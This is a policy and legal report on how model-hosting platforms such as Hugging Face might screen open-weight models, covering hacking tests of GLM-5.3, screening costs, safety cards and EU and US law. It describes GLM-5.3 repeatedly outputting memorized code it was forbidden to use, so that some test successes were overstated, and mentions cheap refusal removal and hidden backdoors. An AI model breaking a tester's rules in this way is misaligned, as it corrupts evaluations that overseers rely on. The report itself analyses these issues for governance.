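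The security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several steps that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In those three, it used its access to one application to reach other services inside the network, worked across several machines, and fixed its scripts when they failed.

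The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less alarmed. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

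### How scoring, memory and time affect the results

Baptista and Chen wrote for Reuters in August that Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's figure of 12% came from the same benchmark and is most likely lower because Z.ai's score includes partial credit. ExploitBench records how many steps toward a complete exploit a model achieves, and Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

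Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing but did not get as far as running its own code on any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A platform would have removed Kimi K3 under a ban on models scoring above 30%, but kept it under a ban on models able to complete an exploit. A safety standard therefore has to specify what counts as success, which tools the model gets, and how many attempts it is allowed.

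The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may succeed repeatedly on one bug and never on another. Even so, a low success rate per attempt should not reassure a platform much.

Memory can distort the results in the other direction. Testers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code reconstructed from memory, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original version can spot the planted flaw by comparison, so its success is weak evidence that it could find one in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already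 in the weights. In some runs, though, the model used the memorized code only to support a conclusion it had already reached, so testers shouldn't dismiss all of those successes.

Irregular forbade the model to output memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answers. A test that checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes, so testers also have to read the model's working. Irregular needed help from AI agents to do this.

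Screening models takes computing power. Britain's AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. A model that used its full allowance would use 875 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $875, not counting staff, longer attack simulations or any biology tests.

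Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. Its finding on GLM-5.3 also came after the weights were public. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month on Hugging Face, so a model that popular could be downloaded about 2 million times during a three-week test. To finish testing before people can download a model, the platform would have to delay the listing or get the weights early. Z.ai spent two weeks with security partners, which suggests that some developers would agree to early access.

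A capability test can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because better tools or more attempts might reveal abilities the testers missed. Someone in the supply chain may also have added a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger will probably never see it.

### Testing again after modification

To apply the executive order's phrase about easy modification, testers have to modify the model themselves and repeat the capability tests. They need to learn how well the model performs without refusals and how much extra training would give it a dangerous skill it lacks. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open weights.

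Testing modified versions of a model is the most expensive step in screening it, because each version is a new model to test. The testers can try only a few of the changes that users might make, and a result can go out of date when somebody finds a better technique. The testers also end up with a more dangerous model than the one they received and have to keep it secure.

Developers could pass these tests more easily if their models had never learned the dangerous material, which they can try to filter out of the training data. Several recent studies found that filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats. One of them, led by O'Brien, who also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, used a filter that took less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

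The strongest result against filtering comes from Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found that it did not work when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter. The studies are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it. Filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

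Filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a programming assistant can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses but has to understand software flaws to avoid or fix them. Even a filtered model might be able to use dangerous information that a user gives it in a document. A platform could reasonably count filtering in a model's favor, but it would still have to test the finished model.

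Developers can also try to train models to resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any of these protections, so the realistic aim is to make tampering more costly. If a developer raised the cost of altering a model from $1,200 to $120,000, most individuals could no longer afford it. But if one person paid and uploaded the result, everyone else could get the altered model for free. Tamper resistance would therefore protect more people if platforms also found and removed altered copies.

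### A worked example

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when most models are harmless. Suppose a platform has 3,000,000 models, of which 6,000 (0.2%) are harmful, and its test catches 95% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag 5,700 harmful models and 29,940 harmless ones. These rates are invented. Measuring the real ones for hacking or biology would require a large set of models that experts already agree are dangerous or harmless.

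The test finds 5,700 of the harmful models. It also flags 1% of the 2,994,000 harmless ones, which is 29,940. Only 16% of the 35,640 flags are right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of models that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful models the test catches, and *f* is the share of harmless models it flags. The example gives 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.00998), or 0.16. If the platform automatically removed every flagged model, it would remove about five harmless models for each harmful one.

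A second test on the flagged models would help a great deal if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. It would again flag 5,415 of the harmful models but only about 299 of the harmless ones. In practice, the two tests would probably share some mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a model for teaching computer security.

The platform could instead test only capable base models and their close derivatives. Suppose there are 30,000 of these and 3,000 (10%) are harmful, half of all the harmful models on the platform. The same test would find 2,850 of the harmful models and wrongly flag 270 harmless ones.

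| Approach (illustrative) | Models given the first test | Harmful models found | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model once | 3,000,000 | 5,700 | 29,940 | 16% |
| Test every model, then retest those flagged | 3,000,000 | 5,415 | about 299 | 95% |
| Test only capable models and close derivatives | 30,000 | 2,850 | 270 | 91% |

Testing fewer models makes the flags much more reliable because harmful models are more common in the selected group, but it leaves 3,000 harmful models unexamined. That may be acceptable in a search for hacking models, since a small model is unlikely to build a browser exploit. It would work poorly for finding models that make sexual images of real women, because many of those are tiny add-ons.

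At $875 a model, the assumed cost of AISI's short tasks, testing all 3,000,000 models would cost about $2.6 billion, and testing 30,000 would cost about $26 million. The first figure is too high, because many models are too small to need such long tests or do not write code. If tracing showed that the 30,000 came from 300 base models, the platform could test just those for about $260,000 and treat close copies of a dangerous one as dangerous too. It would still need to check some copies of the other base models for added skills.

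Most of the false alarms in the example come from testing the platform's existing collection. With 3,000 new models a day and the same rates, the test would flag about 36 a day, roughly 6 of them harmful. A small team could review that many by hand, although a serious dispute over a hacking model might take much longer than a quick look at the model's page. The catch rate would fall over time if uploaders could run the test themselves and adjust their models until they passed.

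### Safety cards

Developers could supply some of the information that these checks need. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a standard safety card for open-weight models. Its main criticism of existing cards is that they give general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content," but omit what the developer tested and the conditions under which the safeguards failed.

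Developers would list the base model and any other models that supplied training data or feedback. They would describe the safety training and who or what judged the answers. They would also report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and gradual pressure over a long conversation, along with the size of the test set and the date. The card also has space for known failures, untested areas and the effort it took to get past the safeguards.

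People who modify a model would have to update or replace its card. The paper suggests storing the answers in machine-readable form so a platform could automatically pass them from a model to its derivatives. This would make tracing easier when uploaders are honest and would cover distillation, which comparing weights can miss.

The card would help less with a decision about dangerous capabilities. It is designed to put a model's origins ahead of its capabilities, and benchmark results are optional. A developer could fill in every recommended section without saying whether the model can build a working exploit. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, which included scores on two hacking benchmarks, was more informative on that point. A platform that wanted to use safety cards for screening should add required fields for capability tests, including results with the model's refusals removed.

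The paper accepts the objection that developers might describe their models too favorably, and suggests outside audits and checks by the platform. Another objection is that mandatory disclosures often fail to help consumers, but the paper argues that people who read model cards have more technical knowledge. It also argues that clear rules would help researchers by telling them what they may do. That argument is plausible for a company with staff to complete the forms. But a student who uploads a small experiment would face several pages of questions, many of them irrelevant, and might leave them blank or copy the answers from another model's card.

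A platform could avoid much of this by asking for the full card only from developers of capable models and asking everyone else to name the base model and describe what they changed. The paper suggests stricter requirements for more capable models.

### What a platform can check today

A platform can already reliably check whether an upload has documentation, whether its files match banned ones, and whether it uses a format that could carry program code. It can probably identify most lightly modified copies of well-known models. It can also test for some narrow functions, such as undressing a person in a photograph, because the output clearly shows whether the model can perform them.

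A platform with expert help can establish that a particular model has dangerous hacking abilities, as several groups did with GLM-5.3. It cannot test every upload this way, but it could test the few most capable releases each month, preferably before listing them, and apply the results to their close copies.

No available test can certify that an open-weight model is safe or will stay safe after modification. Checking whether a model can help with biological weapons would need separate tests, and a realistic one would have to show whether a person could carry out the model's instructions in a laboratory.

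## Legal analysis of what governments can require of platforms

NTIA suggested in 2024 that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, but it did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to do so. That depends on the duty imposed, because a law that requires a platform to act on what it already knows is much easier to defend in court than one that requires it to investigate.

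### Six possible duties

| Duty, roughly from lightest to heaviest | What the platform would do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Publish figures on complaints, removals and appeals | Its own moderation records |
| Notice and takedown | Review a reported model and restrict it if it is unlawful | Whether that one model breaks the law |
| Uploader identification | Verify who is behind an account before accepting models | The uploader's identity, but nothing about the model |
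| Gating | Check downloaders and refuse those who do not qualify | Which models need a gate and who may pass it |
| Ban on knowingly hosting non-compliant models | Remove any model it knows to fail a standard | That the model fails, however it learned this |
| Screening before publication | Test each upload and withhold it until it passes | Whether every upload meets the standard |

A ban on knowingly hosting non-compliant models resembles notice and takedown, except that the platform's knowledge can come from any source, including its own tests. A badly drafted ban could therefore discourage testing, because a platform that doesn't test models learns less about them and so faces less legal risk. A screening requirement removes that incentive by making the platform examine every model, but testing costs money, causes delays and produces false alarms.

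### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to services that store information for their users, such as Hugging Face, which hosts model pages. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it learns of it. Article 16 requires hosts to accept electronic notices from anyone. A notice gives the host this knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

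If someone reports an add-on whose page advertises nude images of a named actress, a moderator can see the problem by reading the page, provided the country bans such material. A true report that GLM-5.3 can build attacks on browsers is harder to act on, because the DSA relies on other laws to define what is illegal, and a general-purpose model does not become illegal just because it can hack. A copy that its uploader altered and advertised for break-ins comes closer to being illegal, because a 2013 EU directive tells member states to criminalize the intentional distribution of programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks. To have the original model removed, a government would probably first have to make distributing it illegal.

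Article 8 forbids any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would very likely break that rule. A government could argue for testing only a narrow group, such as new models above a certain size, and cite *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), but that ruling gives it little support. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts order a host to remove content identical or equivalent to a post already found illegal, but only where the host would not have to make its own assessment. That reasoning would support an order to block exact copies of a banned model, and perhaps close copies that software can identify, but screening new models would require the platform to assess each one itself.

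*Russmedia* (December 2025) is more helpful to supporters of screening. The case concerned a fake advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the online marketplace should have identified advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person concerned. The hosting exemption did not excuse the marketplace from data-protection law. If an add-on reproduces a woman's face in sexual images, she could make a similar claim, provided she could persuade a court that the weights contain her personal data. The ruling would not help someone seeking to have a hacking model screened.

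The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes the lighter duties. When hosts restrict content, they must tell the uploader why, and all but small companies must report on their moderation every year. Online marketplaces must identify the traders who use them, but the DSA doesn't make platforms identify ordinary uploaders. The heaviest obligations, including assessments of risks to society, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face did not disclose a comparable figure, but the article judged that its figure was probably much smaller.

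Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act can exempt a platform from liability for content it stores for users. When Hugging Face runs an image editor in a Space, its own computers produce the picture, so a court might decide that the exemption doesn't cover that picture.

### Providers and hosts under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider," usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that cover hosting. If a company uploads a model it developed to another company's repository, the developer is the provider. The first upload to a public hub for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. Z.ai, not Hugging Face, would therefore normally be responsible for GLM-5.3 under the Act, even though Z.ai is in China.

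Developers of open models have fewer duties if their license allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model and they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

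These exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, but the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

The guidelines are less suited to people who modify models. As a rough test, someone becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $1,200, which buys a tiny fraction of that computing power. So the uploader of an "abliterated" copy normally has no provider duties, the original developer has no practical control over the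 copy, and the host is not a provider.

The Commission could still close this gap. It treats a modifier as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the computing threshold is only an indication of such a change. Removing the refusals of a model that can build working exploits arguably changes its risk significantly. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify in 2025 and left room to change its approach.

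Before the AI Act was final, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* considered whether a host might count as a "distributor" with product-safety duties, and warned that this would conflict with the liability exemption for user uploads. Article 2(5) of the final Act leaves the liability rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) intact, so hosts keep their exemption. A regulator could still argue that a model on the market in breach of the AI Act is itself illegal content, since the DSA's definition includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity." The platform would reply that a developer's missing paperwork does not make a file of weights illegal, and it has the better case when that is the only breach. Its case would be weaker if the Commission had told the developer to withdraw the model because of the danger.

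### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by others. In *Code as Content*, Cheng (2025) contrasts this almost unconditional protection with the EU's notice-and-takedown system. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. It overrides inconsistent state laws but doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

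The law is unsettled on whether a model counts as somebody else's information under Section 230. Hugging Face could argue that weights are a file that a user made and uploaded, and that a claim against it for leaving the file up treats it as a publisher. A victim could argue that a model is a working product, and that Section 230 does not protect companies from claims about defective products. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a speed display in Snapchat, but Snap had designed that feature itself. The platform's argument is stronger when it only stores a model that someone else designed. That argument weakens if the platform also runs the model, because it then helps to create each output.

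Section 230 limits the states more than Congress, which can amend it. Cheng nevertheless advises lawmakers to be careful about increasing platforms' liability for code. Lawmakers wrote their moderation rules with social media in mind, where posts mostly stand alone, whereas software projects depend on one another. Many programs can also depend on a popular base model, as they do on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

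### Free speech and weights

Two appeals court decisions show how American courts might treat model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order was aimed at what the program did.

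People do not write model weights line by line and cannot read them, but a developer could argue that publishing them shares research results and that a model holds knowledge people are entitled to receive. The government would answer that weights communicate nothing until a machine runs them, so a limit on dangerous functions regulates conduct rather than speech. The government's argument is more convincing for a model that breaks into networks by itself than for one that explains how to make a poison, because in the second case the harm comes from the explanation.

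Platforms also have their own speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social network expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed. That reasoning would help Hugging Face resist an order to carry models it dislikes, and perhaps an order about how it ranks them. It would help less against an order to remove a model that nobody may lawfully distribute.

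If courts do treat weights as speech, the six duties would fare differently:

- Plain counts of removals should survive. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they defined categories such as hate speech.
- Uploader identification would run into the right to publish anonymously, which the Supreme Court upheld for political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).
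- Age checks are the easiest kind of gate to defend. The Supreme Court upheld them for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), because states may keep such material from children. That reasoning doesn't extend to vetting adults who want a programming model.
- A hosting ban would need a knowledge requirement. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require him to have known what was in it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, shops would sell only the books their owners had inspected.
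- Screening before publication is the most vulnerable. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and went promptly to court. A capability test that takes three weeks and has no deadline would have trouble meeting those conditions.

A government could avoid most of this by persuading a court that weights are functional products, which it may license before sale as it does medicines. The Supreme Court has not settled whether they are.

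### Export controls

The US government could also use export rules, but these generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

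The exemption for published material comes from a regulation, so the Commerce Department can narrow it. In 2020 it did this for files that let a 3D printer or milling machine make a firearm, which remain subject to export rules even when someone posts them publicly for free. The department could try to do the same for a list of dangerous models. Because foreigners can also download from a public website, a US platform would then have to remove the listed weights or check every downloader.

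The gun-file rule is a useful precedent, but a similar rule for general-purpose models would be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge because such models have thousands of functions, while a file for printing a gun has only one. An export rule would also do little to restrict access to a model like GLM-5.3, which was made in China and is already available abroad.

Weights that a platform releases only to approved applicants may no longer count as published. A platform that gates a model for safety might therefore have to start checking whether export rules apply.

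### California's AB 853

California has already made hosting conditional on a technical standard for labeling AI-generated content. The state's AI Transparency Act requires makers of generative systems to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Each label must give the maker's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. AB 853, a 2025 law, amended the Act so that from January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a system that does not place these labels.

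The text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) defines a hosting platform as a website or application that makes the source code or weights of a generative system available for download. The definition sets no minimum size, so it would cover Hugging Face, GitHub and a university's mirror site. It excludes services that only run models. The drafting is poor. The definition is missing a word, it is unclear what the phrase "by a resident of the state" modifies, and the section that imposes the duty uses a slightly different term from the one defined. A court would probably look past these faults because the purpose is plain.

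The labeling duty applied only to makers of systems with more than 1 million monthly users until SB 1000 removed that threshold on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary written in August on a draft of the bill, explains that hosts previously had to worry mainly about models from perhaps a dozen large companies, but the change adds models from small developers, such as a hobbyist's image generator.

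The ban should not cover language models, because the Act requires labels only in images, video and audio. Read very literally, it would cover every language model, since none of them places such labels. The more natural reading is that a system complies if the labeling section requires nothing of it. On that reading, AB 853 does not apply to GLM-5.3 or any other model that raises concerns about hacking.

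A host violates AB 853 only if it acts "knowingly," and the law does not require it to test uploads. A specific complaint would probably give it that knowledge. Complaints on Hugging Face are public, so a prosecutor could easily find one. The August commentary predicts that platforms' lawyers will prefer blunt solutions, such as filters, blocking Californians or making uploaders attest that their models comply. Attestation seems the most likely, since it is cheap and lets the platform point to the uploader's promise.

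SB 1000 also leaves unclear what an open model must do to comply. It requires labels that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only "to the extent it is technically feasible." Anyone with the weights can delete the step that adds the label. The commentary concludes that either the feasibility clause excuses open weights altogether or publishing them in California is illegal, and that the text does not make clear which. The law could also be read to require that developers supply software that adds labels by default, without being responsible for people who disable it. Even then, a file of weights could not comply alone, because it has no clock and the software that runs it has to record when an image was made.

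Lawmakers knew the labeling technology was immature. TechNet objected in its *Floor Alert* (2025), sent on behalf of an industry coalition, that groups such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity were still developing the standards. SB 1000's sponsor conceded, in a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), that some marking methods could not yet survive file compression or deliberate attack. The legislature also dropped a ban on tools designed mainly to strip out the labels, which was in an earlier version of AB 853 described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). That ban would have suited hosts better, because a moderator can often recognize such a tool from its description.

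Open-source companies won one change to SB 1000. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to a draft that required developers to revoke the license of anyone who disabled the labels, because standard open-source licenses are irrevocable. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the final law lets a developer who knows of an identifiable offender send a notice within 72 hours instead of revoking the license. The recipient then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it. Developers have no duty to look for offenders.

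Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. There is no private right of action, so only public lawyers can sue (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The Act counts each day as a new violation for makers of AI systems, large online platforms and camera manufacturers, but does not mention hosts. A host that knowingly kept 1,000 non-compliant models up for 30 days would owe $5 million if each model counted as one violation, and $150 million if each model counted as a new violation every day.

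A platform could also challenge the hosting duty under Section 230, because the duty penalizes it for making other people's files available. California could cite *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered homes. But the websites could obey that law without monitoring or removing listings. A host can obey AB 853 only by taking files down or blocking access, so the platform's position looks stronger.

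Another state could copy AB 853 but replace the labeling requirement with a test for dangerous capabilities. A platform can check for a label by generating one image and inspecting the file, and SB 1000 takes the label format from "widely adopted specifications" that a standards body has approved. Testing a model for hacking capabilities takes far longer, and there is no agreed specification for it.

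### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address dangerous capabilities, but they regulate developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the California Legislature. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the same revenue threshold for the New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law also covers large frontier developers and will require them to have independent audits from 2028.

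Storing someone else's weights does not make a platform a frontier developer under these laws. NVIDIA, which trains its own models, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but any duties it had as a developer would apply to the models it trained, not the millions that others uploaded. A smaller laboratory could also release a capable open model without reaching the revenue threshold.

SB 53 has its own version of the marginal-risk test. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Because the comparison leaves out other foundation models, a new release does not raise the baseline for the next one, unlike under NTIA's approach.

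### Tools for making abuse imagery

Legislators have gone furthest on child sexual abuse material. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* points out that a moderator can judge a model by what its developer intended, by how people have used it, or by how they might use it. The law has similar tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, used an intent test. It proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. That wording would cover an add-on trained on abuse images, but probably not a general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Older British law may reach further, because it treats data that can be converted into an indecent image of a child as equivalent to the image. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* argues that some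 generative models would qualify as such data. In June 2025, the European Parliament also chose an intent test in its negotiating position on a new directive, voting to criminalize AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offenses.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. A woman could use it to have a fake nude of herself removed from a platform, but not to have the model add-on that produced it removed.

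Australia regulates hosts directly, with duties that respond to how people actually use models. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and applies to services anywhere in the world, to the extent that they serve people in Australia. Under the standard, a "model distribution platform" must act when it learns that people have used a model to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and it must investigate complaints promptly. Its terms must also require uploaders to take steps against such use, which is the rule Hugging Face adopted in 2025. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. A separate code, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers material such as pornography and self-harm content. It also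 has a category for these platforms but exempts them from its risk assessments.

In correspondence with eSafety from May and June 2025, included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub disputed that the standard's model-hosting category applied to it, arguing that distributing models was not one of its purposes. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB, and its separate service for large files caps them at between 2 and 5 GiB, while models often take up several gigabytes.

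eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one purpose of a service, and that users could split a model into several files. It also read the standard as covering code and documentation that help people use models stored elsewhere. It pointed out that a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, or something very close to it, seemed to be available on GitHub even if the original had gone. On this reading, a regulator can reach a site that holds only the instructions for running a model.

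GitHub still disagreed in its next reply, objecting that it does not run the models and so could not detect their misuse. That would be a good objection to a duty to monitor how people use a model after downloading it, but it is weak against most of what eSafety had asked for: suitable terms of use, answers to complaints and action on misuse that GitHub already knew about.

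## What malware, child-abuse and DNA-synthesis screening show

Software registries, social networks and DNA-synthesis companies already screen what people upload or order for dangerous material. Their experience is only a partial guide to AI models. Screening works best when the screener knows what to look for, when the dangerous item is hard to disguise and when few people have a lawful use for it. Its success also depends on whether the screener controls delivery and how many suppliers refuse to take part.

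| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who runs the check | What the checker compares | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware at software registries | The registry | The registry and outside researchers | New code with known malware and suspicious behavior | No, registries choose to do it |
| Known child-abuse images | Legislatures define the offense and hotlines apply the definition | The platform | Fingerprints of uploads with fingerprints on a list | US law compels reporting but not searching |
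| Synthetic DNA | Industry groups and governments | The supplier or a screening company | The order with dangerous sequences, and the customer with identity records | Mostly voluntary, though the US is tightening its rules |

### Malware at software registries

Programmers install packages of code from registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can upload a package, and attackers upload ones that steal passwords. Scanners look for code that resembles earlier malware, or run a package in isolation and check whether it does something suspicious, such as sending files to an unknown server.

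PyPI relies heavily on outsiders for this work. It has one full-time safety employee and a few volunteer administrators, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team*. Researchers used to report malware by email. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a reporting button on each project's page for logged-in users, and researchers can also have their own programs submit reports. PyPI's *Safety and Security Engineer Year in Review* (2024) counted 76 reporters, three of whom had each sent more than 200 reports.

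In 2025 the registry processed more than 2,000 malware reports, and PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of reports within four hours and 92% within 24. These are good results for such a small staff, but they don't measure how much malware went unreported or how often reports were wrong.

A 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, shows that malicious code can spread widely despite a quick response. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the malicious code was uploaded, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package, which stops people from installing it. PyPI's *Incident report LiteLLM Telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) puts normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute and estimates that 40% to 50% of those installs fetched the latest version automatically. At that rate, the malicious code would have reached roughly 100,000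 to 130,000 installations. When attackers hit another package, Telnyx, PyPI's system quarantined it automatically because it gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers.

Quarantine doesn't reach every copy. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) warns that mirror sites may keep malware for longer than PyPI does. Attackers can also upload faster than people can review. The *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* from Sonatype, which sells protection against malicious packages, counted 394,877 new ones across software registries in three months, largely because of one automated campaign. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*, which covers Sonatype's annual figures, reports that one account published more than 150,000 malicious packages within days.

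Hugging Face could easily copy PyPI's reporting system. It could let security laboratories and child-protection groups report models in bulk, and if several trusted reporters flagged the same model, it could hide that model until staff had reviewed it. This system would have been well suited to the hacking models that stayed up in October 2026, because their pages openly advertised their purpose.

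However, malware harms the person who installs it, so victims delete it once they know about it, and companies pay researchers to find it. A model that generates fake nude images of women or writes ransomware does what its user wants and harms somebody else, who may never see the model's page. Hugging Face therefore can't expect downloaders to report such models, or to delete their copies after it removes the original.

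### How far Hugging Face's comparison goes

Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that models designed for harassment or nonconsensual intimate imagery were most like malware. It distinguished them from dual-use models but acknowledged that people can fine-tune a broadly useful model for the same harmful purposes. Among other remedies, it proposed keeping dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of the coding model StarCoder 2 had done by removing known malware.

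Hugging Face's comparison works well for an add-on that makes nude images of a named actress, because removing the add-on barely affects legitimate users. The comparison doesn't cover GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, because most people who download a capable programming model want to write programs. It therefore supports removing models built to hurt people, but is little help with the dual-use models that NTIA had asked about.

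### Fingerprints of known child-abuse images

Two hotlines keep the best-known lists of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that gets most of its money from internet companies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American nonprofit with substantial federal funding. Their analysts examine images that the public, the police and platforms send them, and decide whether each one meets the legal definition. If it does, they add its fingerprint to a list. A platform can then compare every upload with the list without possessing the original images.

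Some of these fingerprints are hashes of the exact file, which stop matching if anyone changes a single pixel. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture to a standard size, removes the color, and records how brightness changes across a grid as a set of numbers. It treats two pictures as the same if their numbers are close enough, so a resized or compressed copy still matches.

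False matches are very rare. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, has put the rate at about one in 50 billion. The lists also seem accurate. The company Concentrix audited more than half a million entries on NCMEC's list and confirmed 99.99% of them. Missed images are a bigger problem. Researchers at Imperial College London showed in 2022 that small, deliberate changes could hide almost any picture from several perceptual-hashing systems. An image that no analyst has seen will not match anything either, and nobody knows what share of the material in circulation is on the lists. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, mostly from platforms, but these cover only material that was detected.

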